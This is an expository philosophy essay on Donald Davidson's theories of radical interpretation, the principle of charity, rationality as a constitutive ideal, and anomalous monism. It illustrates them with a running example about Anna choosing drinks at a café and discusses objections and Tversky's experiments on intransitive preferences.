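Experiments on choice ran into trouble when the prizes were not money. In 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried to measure what records of classical music were worth to seven music students. The students often preferred one record to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, probably because the records seemed too much alike. People also don't always make the same choice when they face the same options again, and Davidson and Marschak started from this observation in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958).

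According to Lepore and Ludwig, Davidson drew two lessons from this work. The first was that a few formal conditions on simple concepts can define a powerful structure. The second was that a formal theory by itself "says nothing about the world", and that we interpret it by applying it to data. He also said that without decision theory he might not have appreciated the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth, because he would not have known what it was like to have a serious theory.

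### Starting without the language

We offered Anna "coffee if the café is open" and assumed that she understood those words as we do. The experimenters at Stanford assumed the same about their students. If Anna thought that "cocoa" meant a kind of tea, our measurements would be wrong, however carefully we made them. And if we had no language in common with her, we couldn't have offered her the gambles.

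Radical interpretation is the attempt to work out what someone means, believes and wants without already knowing her language or any of her attitudes in detail. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language from what its speakers say in response to their surroundings. Davidson read the manuscript of Quine's *Word and Object* when Quine visited Stanford in 1958–59, and later wrote that it changed his life.

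In his early work on the subject, Davidson took as evidence the sentences that a speaker holds true. Suppose Anna speaks an unknown language, and we notice that she assents to a certain sentence whenever the coffee is ready. Her assent depends on both what she takes the sentence to mean and what she believes. If we knew that she believed the coffee was ready, we could guess what the sentence meant, and if we knew what it meant, we could tell what she believed. The same problem arose with belief and desire in the example of Anna's walk.

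Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must find the speaker largely consistent and largely right about the world. If we assume that Anna is right about whether the coffee is ready, we can tentatively take her sentence to mean that it is. Davidson later divided the principle into two, as Lepore and Ludwig explain. Under the principle of coherence, we should find her attitudes rational on the whole, both in what she infers and what she does. Under the principle of correspondence, we should take her to be responding to the same features of the world that we would respond to in similar circumstances.

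We can still think that Anna is sometimes wrong. Say she looks across the street, sees the café's lights on, and assents to a sentence that we have been translating as "The café is open". We have been to the door and seen a notice saying that it is closed. If we always treated her as right, we would have to translate the sentence as something like "The lights are on". But in her place we would also have thought that the café was open, so the principle of correspondence lets us keep the translation and attribute a mistake. The principle also helps us decide which of the many causes of her belief the belief is about. The lights affect her eyes and optic nerves too, but in her place we would take ourselves to be thinking about the café, so we take her to be thinking about it as well.

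Davidson admits that it is hard to say exactly where agreement matters most. He suggests we should look for agreement about general laws more than about particular cases, and about what anyone can see more than about what is hidden. He thinks we should also look for agreement about what counts as evidence for what, especially when the evidence is close to being part of the meaning. For example, we would doubt a translation of a word as "coffee" if the speaker thought the smell of coffee had no bearing on whether the word applied.

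To find out what Anna counts as evidence, we need to know how far her confidence in one sentence rises when her confidence in another does, not just which sentences she holds true. Measuring these degrees of belief requires decision theory, which assumes that we already understand the sentences. So we have to work out her degrees of belief and the meanings of her sentences together.

### From preferences among sentences to meanings

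Davidson's solution in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) starts from a single attitude, preferring one sentence true rather than another. We might know that Anna has such a preference without knowing what either sentence means. Her preference depends on what she takes the sentences to mean, how much she values the situations they describe, and how likely she thinks various things would be if they were true. Davidson hoped to work out meanings, values and probabilities together from enough of these preferences.

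He couldn't use Ramsey's gambles, because we can't tell that a sentence offers Anna coffee on condition that a coin lands heads until we understand a good deal of her language. He turned instead to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without gambles. Jeffrey gives every proposition a desirability, which is roughly how good things would be, on average, if it were true. Davidson applies the same idea to sentences. If *s* and *t* can't both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, the desirability of "*s* or *t*" is an average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities, *p* and *q*:

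des(*s* or *t*) = [*p* × des(*s*) + *q* × des(*t*)] / (*p* + *q*)

Now let *t* be the negation of *s*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so we can drop the bottom line:

des(*s* or not-*s*) = *p* × des(*s*) + *q* × des(not-*s*)

"*s* or not-*s*" is a logical truth, and Anna gains nothing by its being true, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. We can then work out the probability of *s* from two desirabilities:

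*p* = 1 / [1 − des(*s*)/des(not-*s*)]

Suppose Anna is already on her way to the café, and let *s* be "The café is open". On our earlier scale, its being open was worth 1, its being shut 0, and her prospects as things stood 0.75. Jeffrey's zero is at her prospects as things stand, so we subtract 0.75 from each value. The café's being open is then worth 0.25 and its being shut −0.75. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.25/0.75), which is 0.75, as before. The desirabilities can be thought of as good and bad news. Because Anna expects the café to be open, she would be only a little pleased to learn that it is, but very disappointed to learn that it is shut. The more confident she is, the less the good news would please her and the more the bad news would disappoint her.

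We have still used the word "not". Jeffrey could use it freely because he worked with propositions, which already have their meanings. Davidson has only sentences he can't yet understand, so he must first find the words in Anna's language that work like "not", "and" and "or".

Davidson starts from the fact that the desirabilities of a sentence and its negation can't both be above zero or both below it, since the formula makes them average out at zero. So Anna can't prefer both sentences to a logical truth. He also uses the fact that we can define all the basic connectives of logic in terms of one, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". For example, "not both *s* and *s*" means "not *s*". We can also build a logical truth with the stroke as the only connective.

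Suppose Anna's language has a word "blik" that joins two sentences, and we know only that the truth of the whole depends on the truth of the parts. If "blik" means "not both", then "*s* blik *s*" is the negation of *s*, and we can use "blik" to build a compound that is a logical truth. So we check that Anna never prefers both *s* and "*s* blik *s*" to that compound, and never prefers the compound to both of them. If "blik" meant "and", "*s* blik *s*" would be equivalent to *s*, and the check would fail as soon as she preferred any sentence to the compound. Davidson concludes that if the check succeeds for all sentences, and "*s* blik *s*" is not equally desirable for every *s*, then "blik" can only mean "not both". He credits the Swedish logician Stig Kanger with showing him why an earlier version of this step failed.

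We can use "blik" to identify the words for "not", "and" and "or", because logically equivalent sentences must be equally desirable. For example, if Anna always values a sentence with "ta" in front of it exactly as she values "*s* blik *s*", then "ta" means "not". Jeffrey's method then gives us a probability and a desirability for every sentence, which tell us how confident Anna is of it and how much she would like it to be true. We still don't know what any of the sentences is about.

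To find out what Anna's sentences mean, we first look at how the ones she accepts are related. If she accepts a sentence of the form "*a* is *b*" and another of the form "*a* is F", and regularly goes on to accept "*b* is F", we have probably found her word for identity. From similar patterns, we can work out her words for "all" and "some" and how she builds sentences out of names and predicates. Next we look at how her confidence in a sentence varies with what happens around her. If it is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, we tentatively interpret the sentence as "The coffee is ready", one of Davidson's own examples. For words less closely tied to what she can see, such as a word for caffeine, we rely on what she treats as evidence for applying them.

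We end up with a theory of truth of the kind Tarski devised, adapted to cover words like "I" and "now". From a limited number of rules about words, we can derive the conditions under which any sentence in Anna's language is true. For French, we would derive that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. We need such rules because she might use an unlimited number of sentences, so we could never interpret them one by one.

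Davidson relies on coherence from the start, when he assumes that Anna's preferences fit Jeffrey's formula and that she values logically equivalent sentences equally. Correspondence comes in when we connect her sentences with coffee and rain. The assumption about equivalent sentences is very strong, because two sentences can be equivalent without Anna noticing, and she may well prefer one of them. Davidson says elsewhere in the paper that we should assume consistency "up to a point at least", but his argument about "blik" has no obvious room for exceptions.

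It is also unclear how we would discover which of two sentences Anna would rather have true when we can't understand either. Davidson admits that someone would have to devise a way of telling. He thinks the risk is small because a theory based on the wrong behaviour would yield nothing intelligible. This seems reasonable for crude mistakes, such as taking Anna's frowns for approval, but less convincing for slight ones, because we could blame the odd results on her irrationality.

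Davidson called the construction a conceptual exercise. He did not claim that people come to understand one another in this way, or that children learn to speak by it. He wanted to show that we could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, without knowing any of them in advance. The exercise can show this even though nobody could collect all the preferences, as long as the steps follow from one another.

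### When several interpretations fit

Davidson thought that more than one interpretation might fit all the evidence. Suppose Anna calls a kiosk with no seats a "café". She may mean what we mean by the word and believe that there are tables round the back. Or she may use the word for any place that sells coffee, and have no false belief about the kiosk. We could probably settle this case by walking round the back with her. But Davidson, following Quine, held that we can always change some of what we take a person's words to mean, if we adjust the beliefs we attribute to her to compensate. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of interpretation.

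Davidson thought this no more troublesome than being able to record the same weights in grams or in ounces. Temperature is a closer comparison for Ramsey's values, because we choose the zero as well as the size of the unit. We gave coffee 1 and nothing 0, but we could have given them 100 and 50. Tea would then have been worth 75, still halfway between them, just as the temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Anna's probability that the café is open would still have been 0.75.

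Jeffrey's theory leaves more undetermined. As Davidson explains, we can account for the same preferences with different desirabilities if we also change the probabilities. We said that an open café was worth 0.25 to Anna and a shut one −0.75, so her probability of its being open was 0.75. If a shut café is instead worth −2.25, the formula makes her probability 0.9. Provided we adjust the numbers for all her other sentences correspondingly, and none of her prospects is too terrible, she will have exactly the same preferences as before. We therefore can't tell from her preferences whether she is fairly confident that the café is open and would mind moderately if it were shut, or is very confident and would mind a great deal.

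Davidson regarded this extra freedom as appropriate because it resembles the freedom we have with meanings and beliefs. But it doesn't seem much like the choice between grams and ounces, which never changes which of two parcels is heavier. Suppose Anna also gives a 0.8 chance to a bus being late on the other side of town, which doesn't matter to her at all. That probability is the same on both assignments, but she is more confident about the bus than about the café on one and less confident on the other.

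Ramsey's method would decide between the two assignments, but only because he assumes that Anna's confidence in an event doesn't depend on the prize. The assignment that makes her probability 0.9 violates this assumption. She would have to give a coin a 0.75 chance of landing heads when heads would bring her coffee, but only a 0.25 chance when tails would bring it. That would be an odd belief about an ordinary coin, so a charitable interpreter has some reason to prefer the assignment on which she is less confident about the café.

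## Whether the interpreter must assume rationality

We chose between two accounts of Anna's confidence by assuming that she wouldn't believe anything very odd about a coin. We could treat this assumption as a good bet, since most people are fairly sensible, and drop it when we met someone who wasn't. Davidson thought that an interpreter could never drop it altogether. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), argues roughly as follows:

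1. We can attribute an attitude to someone only as part of a whole pattern of attitudes.
2. An attitude has the content it has because of its place in the pattern.
3. If the pattern is too incoherent, its parts have no definite content, and there is nothing left for the person to be confused about.
4. So anyone who has attitudes at all has largely coherent ones, and a standard of rationality governs every attribution we make.

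Davidson calls this standard the constitutive ideal of rationality because it helps define belief and desire, much as the rules of tennis help define a serve.

The first two premises make up the holism of attitudes. Davidson approaches it through behaviourists' failure to define mental terms by behaviour alone. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when someone asks him. This works only if he understands English, takes the sounds as a question and means to answer it. Each of these conditions is mental, and replacing it with a description of behaviour requires further mental conditions.

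Taking beliefs away from Anna makes the second premise easier to see. She could believe that the café is open while wrongly thinking that it sells only tea, or even that nobody ever pays there. But if she also thinks that a café has no door, serves nothing and is a kind of weather, we no longer have any reason to say that her belief is about a café.

The third premise is more controversial. The philosopher John Campbell objects that, in principle, any psychological state can cause any other, and describes people whose beliefs have effects that make no rational sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* replies that Campbell assumes we already know what these people believe. If Anna could be irrational in nearly everything, her walk to the café would fit the belief that it was shut, a desire for coffee, and a habit of going wherever she expected to be disappointed.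 It would fit countless other combinations equally well, so we would have no grounds for choosing among them.

This shows that an interpreter needs to assume some rationality, but not yet that Anna must be rational, because she might have definite beliefs that nobody could discover. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis finds this gap throughout Davidson's work. Davidson moves from what an interpreter must do to what belief is, and so relies on interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. Ellis finds little argument for this view in Davidson, and what argument there is appeals to interpretation again.

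Davidson can close part of the gap with his second premise, which is about attitudes rather than interpreters. If Anna's belief is about the café partly because of its connections with her other beliefs, then scrambling all those connections would leave it with no content, whether or not anyone tried to understand her. But this doesn't show that a well-informed interpreter could discover everything she believes.

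### The analogy with length

Davidson compares the ideal of rationality with the principles that let us measure length. One of these is that "longer than" is transitive. If we write L(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is longer than *y*", the principle is:

L(*x*, *y*) and L(*y*, *z*) → L(*x*, *z*)

The relation must also be asymmetric, so that if one rod is longer than another, the second isn't longer than the first. And we need some way of telling which of two rods is longer. Davidson leaves the test unspecified, but we could lay them side by side with one pair of ends level and see which sticks out at the other. If O(*x*, *y*) means that *x* sticks out beyond *y*, we have:

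O(*x*, *y*) → L(*x*, *y*)

Together, these principles imply that we will never find three rods such that the first sticks out beyond the second, the second beyond the third, and the third beyond the first. If we seemed to find them, no three numbers could be their lengths, since each number would have to be greater than itself. We might say that "longer than" isn't transitive after all, but then we could no longer assign lengths to anything. We might say the test was wrong, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we might say the rods weren't rigid, perhaps because one of them warmed up between comparisons. Davidson thinks we aren't forced to give any one of these answers. He thinks the whole set of principles for measuring length partly settles what it is to be a system of rigid physical objects.

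The music students whose preferences among records were circular raise the same problem, since no values assigned to the three records could fit such preferences. We could conclude that the students had no real preferences among those records, that the questions were a poor test, or that they changed their minds between answers.

But we could also conclude that the students were being slightly irrational, and we have no similar option with the rods. Davidson says that transitivity must hold without exception for us to assign any lengths at all, whereas a person can occasionally violate a norm of rationality and still have beliefs and preferences. So the analogy helps explain how a principle can be part of what we mean by a concept, but it makes the ideal of rationality look stricter than it can be.

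The analogy with length also cannot show why the mental should be exempt from strict laws. Length has constitutive principles too, and Davidson thinks that physical laws depend on them. He later accepted that holism alone does not distinguish the mental from the physical, because every system of measurement is holistic.

### Emeralds, rain and strict laws

A strict law has no exceptions, and we can state it fully in the terms of a closed and complete theory. Davidson thinks no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones, because the two kinds of description don't suit each other. He uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain what he means by "suit".

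Something is "grue" if someone observes it before a time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. All emeralds observed before *t* are both green and grue. They give us reason to expect other emeralds to be green, but not to be grue, since then they would have to be blue. Goodman concluded that "grue" is unfit for use in laws. Davidson thinks it is unfit only for laws about emeralds. Let an "emerire" be an emerald that someone observes before *t*, or a sapphire that nobody observes before *t*. "All emerires are grue" follows from the laws that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, and Davidson sees no reason to deny that it is a law too.

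Davidson thinks mental and physical terms are more like "emerald" and "grue" than like "emerald" and "green". But he admits this overstates the case, because we learn from experience how physical and mental events go together. When rain hits Anna's window, she usually comes to believe that it is raining, and we can reasonably expect her to do so next time.

The two generalizations differ in how we could improve them. We can make "Water boils at 100°C" more accurate by adding the air pressure and the amount of salt in the water, all within the vocabulary of physics. Davidson calls such generalizations homonomic. To improve the one about Anna, we have to add that she is paying attention and doesn't think a neighbour is washing the windows, and these conditions have exceptions of their own. Davidson calls a generalization heteronomic if we can make it precise only by moving to another vocabulary,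 here perhaps one of water, glass and nerve cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* treats this distinction as too problematic to base the argument on, and instead contrasts strict laws with those that hold "other things being equal". Davidson allows any number of these hedged laws about the mind, so he doesn't deny that psychologists can discover regularities.

Davidson thinks we can't spell out all the other things that have to be equal, because we attribute beliefs and physical states on the basis of different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone proposes a law that anyone whose brain is in a certain state believes that the café is open. Anna's brain is in that state, but she tells a friend that the café is shut, walks past it and buys coffee elsewhere. We would probably deny that she believed it was open, because we have to make sense of everything she says and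 does. A scientist examining her brain would have no such reason to change the reading. Davidson concludes that mental and physical descriptions cannot be tightly connected if each is to "retain allegiance to its proper source of evidence".

We can't avoid the problem by settling on one interpretation of Anna and refusing to revise it, because we would have to choose one that would still be acceptable given all possible evidence, and we never have all of it.

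Davidson doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion. He allows that some long physical description might apply to exactly the events that a mental description picks out. If only finitely many people ever decided to go out for coffee, we could list their decisions in physical terms. But the list would give us no basis for expecting anything about a further decision, so it wouldn't be a law.

The argument needs something more, because physical concepts with different constitutive principles can still be connected by law. Length and temperature are such concepts, and laws describe how far a metal rod expands when heated. Davidson would reply that one comprehensive theory covers both length and temperature. But the dispute is about whether some theory could also cover belief.

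The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to supply what was missing. Let M1 be believing both that it is Monday and that the café is shut on Mondays, and let M2 be believing that the café is shut. Kim thinks that M1 leads to M2 as a matter of necessity, since we couldn't make sense of someone who was in M1 but not in M2. Now suppose that strict laws connected these states with brain states:

P1 ↔ M1

P2 ↔ M2

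Substituting brain states for mental states in the rational principle M1 → M2 would give P1 → P2, a law about brains. Physical laws could have been different, but on Kim's view the rational principle could not. If each followed from the other, either the rational principle would be contingent or the physical law would be necessary. To avoid this, Kim rejects the laws connecting mind and brain.

Davidson can't accept this argument as it stands, because he rejects strict laws about beliefs too. He held that someone can believe the premises of an argument and never draw the conclusion, so the problem may be M1 → M2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kim could say instead that, necessarily, M1 leads to M2, other things being equal. It describes this version as promising but notes that we may not be entitled to swap mental and physical terms inside a claim about what is necessary,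 and it doesn't settle the question.

### From lawlessness to monism

Davidson uses the absence of strict mental laws to argue that mental events are physical:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. When one event causes another, some strict law covers them under some description.
3. There are no strict laws in which events have mental descriptions.
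4. So a mental event that causes a physical event must also have a physical description, under which a strict law covers it.
5. Any event with a physical description is a physical event.

Anna remembers that the café is open, and this causes her to stand up and walk to the door. On Davidson's view, her remembering is also an event that physics could describe, and a strict law connects that event with the movement of her legs. The same reasoning applies when a physical event, such as the sound of rain, causes a mental one.

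Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because it says that mental events are physical events, and it is anomalous because it says that no strict laws apply to those events as mental. Davidson identifies individual, dated mental events with physical events. Anna's remembering on Tuesday and her remembering on Wednesday might each be a brain event without being brain events of the same kind. Earlier philosophers had usually assumed that we could identify pains with brain events only if we discovered a law that pains of a certain kind always accompany brain events of a certain kind. Davidson's view needs no such law, so we can know that Anna's remembering is some physical event without knowing which one.

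He adds that the mental depends on the physical, or "supervenes" on it, so that two events can't be exactly alike physically and differ mentally. This doesn't give us a way to define one in terms of the other. There is a further dispute about whether Anna's remembering causes anything in virtue of being a remembering.

In this argument, the ideal of rationality supports only the claim that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Davidson also denies that there are strict laws with mental descriptions alone, but his reason there is that things outside the mind keep interfering with it. A falling roof tile might stop Anna before she acted on her decision, so a law that mentioned only decisions and actions would be incomplete. The strict law comes from the second premise, and the remaining description must be physical if, as the argument assumes, only physics can offer a closed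 system of such laws. Without the ideal, a dualist could say that a strict law connected Anna's non-physical remembering directly with her legs. But the ideal alone doesn't imply that any mental event is physical.

The second premise has the weakest support. In 1970 Davidson assumed it without argument. In the 1990s he argued that without the idea of a law, we can't distinguish real changes in objects from changes in how we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that hedged laws would be enough to draw this distinction. Quantum physics is less of a problem for the premise, because a probabilistic law can still be strict if it leaves out nothing that makes a difference.

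Manuel de Pinedo raises a different worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*. He asks what basis Davidson has for identifying mental events with physical ones if mental and physical descriptions each have their own constitutive principles. To say that Anna's remembering is a certain brain event, we need a way of counting events that belongs to neither kind of description. Davidson came to think that events are the same if they occupy the same place and time, but it is hard to say exactly where in Anna her remembering takes place without first identifying it with something in her brain.

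Someone who mainly wants to know how to explain Anna's walk need not worry about any of this. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, rejects anomalous monism but still accepts Davidson's account of meaning and thought. The ideal of rationality has to be judged on grounds other than anomalous monism.

### Truth and intelligible error

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that the principle of charity can't be true. If we could interpret people only by finding most of their beliefs true, the traditional problem of how anyone knows that there is an external world would not even arise, which McGinn thinks is absurd. In his view, an interpreter should first work out what people's perceptual experiences are like, and only then what they believe and mean.

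Davidson accepted that his view defeated this kind of scepticism and counted that as an advantage. He could say that the sceptic's question arises but has an answer. Any one of Anna's beliefs might be false, but most of them could not be, because the ordinary causes of her simplest beliefs help determine what those beliefs are about.

Still, McGinn's method seems to work in some cases where Davidson's would struggle. Suppose Anna has unknowingly spent the morning in a headset that shows her a perfect simulation of her street. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, but if we know what she is seeing, we can easily understand why she thinks the café is open. Davidson can fairly reply, about a single morning, that she learned what cafés were from real ones. But this also shows that we understand her errors by tracing where they came from, without having to treat her beliefs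 about the street as true.

This favours the American philosopher Richard Grandy's 1973 proposal that we should try to avoid attributing errors we can't explain, rather than try to interpret people as being right as often as possible. Suppose the café has always closed at six, and the sign on its door lists that time, but this morning the owner decided to close at four and told nobody. Anna believes it closes at six, as we would in her place. If we wanted her to have as many true beliefs as possible, we would have some reason to say that she believes it closes at four.

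Davidson could accept most of this, since his later principle of correspondence already allows for mistakes we would have made too. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) notes that he accepted that this principle can conflict with the principle of coherence, because we may have to attribute a false belief to someone to make sense of the rest of what she thinks. The interpreter aims to understand her as well as possible, and treating her beliefs as true is usually a means to that.

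Even Grandy's proposal is too strict if it means that Anna can make only the mistakes we would make. We can understand someone who misses an inference that almost anyone would draw, perhaps because she is exhausted or hates the conclusion. Her mistake has to make sense given what we know about her, but we need not be able to imagine making it ourselves.

### By our own lights

Davidson says in *Mental Events* that we should try to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all judged by our own standards. This sounds parochial, because an interpreter who met someone with very different standards might attribute her own to him and wrongly believe she had understood him.

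Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, makes a version of this complaint. He imagines a Catholic parishioner who says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing" but goes to mass every Sunday and professes her faith there. The deacon takes her at her word and thinks she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest thinks she believes in it, because he considers taking part in the life of the Church the surest sign of belief. The two men agree about what she says, does and feels. Curry argues that people in different cultures use a variety of norms to attribute beliefs, and that the priest and the deacon may both be right, each by his own model of belief.

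If a priest and a deacon disagree about whether a parishioner really believes, then on Davidson's view, as Curry explains it, at least one of them has made a mistake or lacks some evidence. This may be too strong, since there might be no further fact about whether someone so divided really believes. But the priest and the deacon can disagree about her only because they agree about so much else. Both think she knows what Easter is, means what she says in Bible study and sees the point of her own questions. If one of them thought she was talking about gardening, it would be much harder to say he was right by his own model.

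Judging Anna by our own standards also doesn't require her to share our tastes or opinions. We can understand her even if she values solitude more than we do, or cares more about coffee than about finishing her work. Disagreeing with us doesn't by itself make her irrational either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to think of irrationality as a conflict between a person's attitudes and her own standards. We have to start from our standards because we have no others at first, but we can discover that hers are different.

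The South African philosopher John McDowell goes further. He thinks that when we finally understand someone after a struggle, we sometimes find that our own idea of what is reasonable needed correcting. According to the encyclopedia, this isn't Davidson's view. Davidson speaks of revising an interpretation when new evidence comes in, not of revising the standards, and new evidence is often all we need. This is right about Davidson. But an interpreter who could never learn anything about good reasoning from the people she interpreted really would be parochial, so Davidson's view is better with McDowell's addition.

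We can't revise everything at once, though. If we gave up the idea that people generally avoid open contradictions, we couldn't tell what anyone believed. It is much easier to give up a view about how much weight someone should give to the future, and easier still to give up one about what is worth wanting. "A lover of the good" is therefore the least plausible part of Davidson's formula, unless it means only that we should be able to see some appeal in what the person wants.

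### Whose norm is it?

Timothy Schroeder argues in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* (2003) that Davidson's ideal isn't a norm. On his account, a norm needs a "categorisation scheme", which sorts things into those that meet the norm and those that don't, and a "force-maker", which makes it the case that things *ought* to meet it. Davidson says that believers must be largely rational, but in Schroeder's view he never explains why they ought to be. Similarly, a triangle must have three sides, but a shape with four sides doesn't violate a norm.

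Curry replies that the norm applies to interpreters. On Curry's view, we ought to interpret Anna in the way that makes her most intelligible, and what she believes depends on how we ought to interpret her. Schroeder had anticipated this reply, objecting that there are also better and worse ways to interpret radio signals from space, but this doesn't make quasars normative. Curry answers that quasars would exist without astronomers, whereas for Davidson there are no beliefs without interpretation.

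Curry's answer works only if we accept interpretationism. Those who don't accept it can still say that Anna commits herself to something when she forms a belief. If she believes that the café is shut on Mondays and that today is Monday, but still sets off there expecting coffee, she has gone wrong by standards she accepts herself. This doesn't explain why anyone ought to be rational, so Schroeder has found a real gap. But Davidson doesn't need to fill it for the argument of *Mental Events*, which requires only that rationality helps determine which attitudes a person has. Schroeder agrees that Davidson's theory includes this.

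### How demanding the ideal can be

In *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman makes the most important objection here, which is that Davidson conflates two versions of the ideal. In the robust version, people draw all the consequences of their beliefs, never contradict themselves, follow the evidence and want what they should. In the minimal version, they make only the inferences that every mind is disposed to make.

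Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope", which can describe anyone's brain in as much detail as we like. Every time it has detected a certain brain state, the person has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. Then it detects the state in someone who couldn't reasonably believe this. Davidson would refuse to attribute the belief, and the supposed law linking the state to the belief would fail. But if the standard is the robust one, Jackman sees no reason to refuse, because people often believe things they couldn't reasonably believe.

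If the standard is minimal rationality, we would have to reject a cerebroscope's report of a belief that violated it, but the cerebroscope might never produce such a report. The American philosopher Brian Loar proposed fifteen simple logical constraints on belief. One is that someone who believes that neither *p* nor *q* is true doesn't believe *p* and doesn't believe *q*. Loar thought that brain states could be related to one another as these constraints require. As a functionalist, he held that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain role in a system. A cerebroscope that detected states by their roles would then never report a belief that violated minimal rationality. So according to Jackman, Davidson's argument fails on either standard, because the robust ideal doesn't govern all our attributions and something physical can match the minimal one.

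The best reply is that the ideal applies to the whole pattern of a person's attitudes and not to each attitude separately. Suppose the cerebroscope detects the rhubarb state in Anna, who also believes that no plant with poisonous leaves is nourishing and that rhubarb leaves are poisonous. We would still attribute to her the belief that rhubarb is nourishing, and say that she hadn't connected her beliefs. But if she also refuses rhubarb because she thinks it has no food value, tells her friends so and wins arguments about it, we would start to doubt the machine. No single conflict is enough to make us withhold the belief, and we couldn't use a list of permitted conflicts to decide when to withhold it.

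It is hard to see how we could write such a list. Davidson's norms require us to reason logically, to believe what all our evidence supports, to change as few beliefs as possible when something surprises us, and to act on our judgement of everything relevant. Nobody has time to do all of these things properly. Anna, for example, may not have time both to check her reasoning about the opening hours and to get to the café before it closes. If there is no fixed ranking of these norms, each holds only other things being equal, and an interpreter has to weigh them case by case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some remarks in Davidson's later work suggest that there is such a ranking and others suggest that there isn't.

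This reading of the ideal fits how we understand people better than the robust or the minimal reading does. Anna's attitudes must be coherent enough for us to say what they are about, and we must be able to make sense of her making the mistakes she does, but she can sometimes fall short of any particular norm. This gives us good reason to test a cerebroscope's results against the rest of what she says and does, but weaker reason to think that no strict law could predict what we would find, because how we weigh evidence about Anna might follow a rule that nobody has managed to state.

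## What to do when behaviour looks irrational

Suppose we offer Anna drinks two at a time. She chooses tea over cocoa, cocoa over coffee, and coffee over tea. If she always chooses the drink she values more, and u(*x*) is the value she gives to *x*, then:

u(tea) > u(cocoa)

u(cocoa) > u(coffee)

u(coffee) > u(tea)

The first two lines imply that tea is worth more to her than coffee, and the third implies the opposite. So no three numbers fit her choices, just as none fitted the music students' preferences among records. Her preferences could also cost her money. Say she has a coffee and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one she prefers. She pays for cocoa, then tea, then coffee, and ends up with the drink she started with, but 30p poorer. Such a person is usually called a "money-pump", the term Tversky (1969) uses in *Intransitivity of Preferences*.

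An interpreter who has to find Anna largely rational can still decide that she has made a mistake here. But it makes sense to start with the explanations that find the least fault with her. We may have misdescribed the drinks, which would be our mistake. Her tastes or information may have changed between answers, or her choices may have been partly random. If none of these explanations works, we can conclude that she is being irrational.

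### Before we call Anna irrational

Perhaps we offered Anna tea or cocoa at home, but coffee or tea at the café, where the tea is always stewed. Then she was choosing among four drinks, and her choices fit the values 3 for tea at home, 2 for cocoa, 1 for coffee and 0 for tea at the café.

This explanation is easy to overuse. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson imagines someone who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each time the extra space seems worth $200. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because an extra $400 is too much. She says she will take the large house if all three are available, and that she prefers the small one to it only when the medium one isn't on offer. Davidson admits that he might have trouble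 explaining why this is irrational.

We could remove a cycle by treating "the small house when the medium one is available" and "the small house when it isn't" as different options. If we did this for every cycle, nobody's preferences could ever be circular, and we could learn nothing about one choice from another. We should redescribe an option only when the difference matters to the person. We can check whether stewed tea matters to Anna by offering her a fresh pot at the café.

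If we asked Anna one question at breakfast and another at bedtime, her tastes may also have changed in between. Or she may have learned that the coffee was decaffeinated. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car, until the price reaches $2,593. Then he decides that he would rather have the simplest car. He may have changed his mind about the extras, but he may also have had circular preferences throughout. We can ask Anna all three questions again within a minute. If she keeps giving the same answers, a change of taste could explain them only if her tastes kept changing in step with our questions, which is hard to believe.

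Noise is a better explanation if Anna hardly cares which drink she gets. Three drinks make three pairs, and her choices from them can come out in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, so someone who chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. To rule out noise, we have to offer her the same pairs repeatedly.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Tversky did this with gambles. The riskiest of his five gambles gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the safest gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as black sectors on a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. When the same people compared the riskiest gamble with the safest, he expected them to notice the difference in chance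 and choose the safest.

Tversky tried out eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers looked promising. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles twenty times. Tversky counted a student as preferring a gamble if he chose it more than half the time, and by this measure six of the eight had circular preferences. For each pair of neighbouring gambles in the series, one student chose the riskier one between 75 and 85 per cent of the time. But when he chose between the riskiest and the safest gambles, he took the safest 85 per cent of the time.

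Another student described his method almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. Asked whether it might make his preferences circular, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. Most of the students thought people's preferences should not be circular and were confident that their own weren't. Tversky also cites evidence that people who are shown that their preferences are circular tend to revise their choices. This supports Davidson's claim that someone with circular preferences violates standards she already has, whether or not she could state them.

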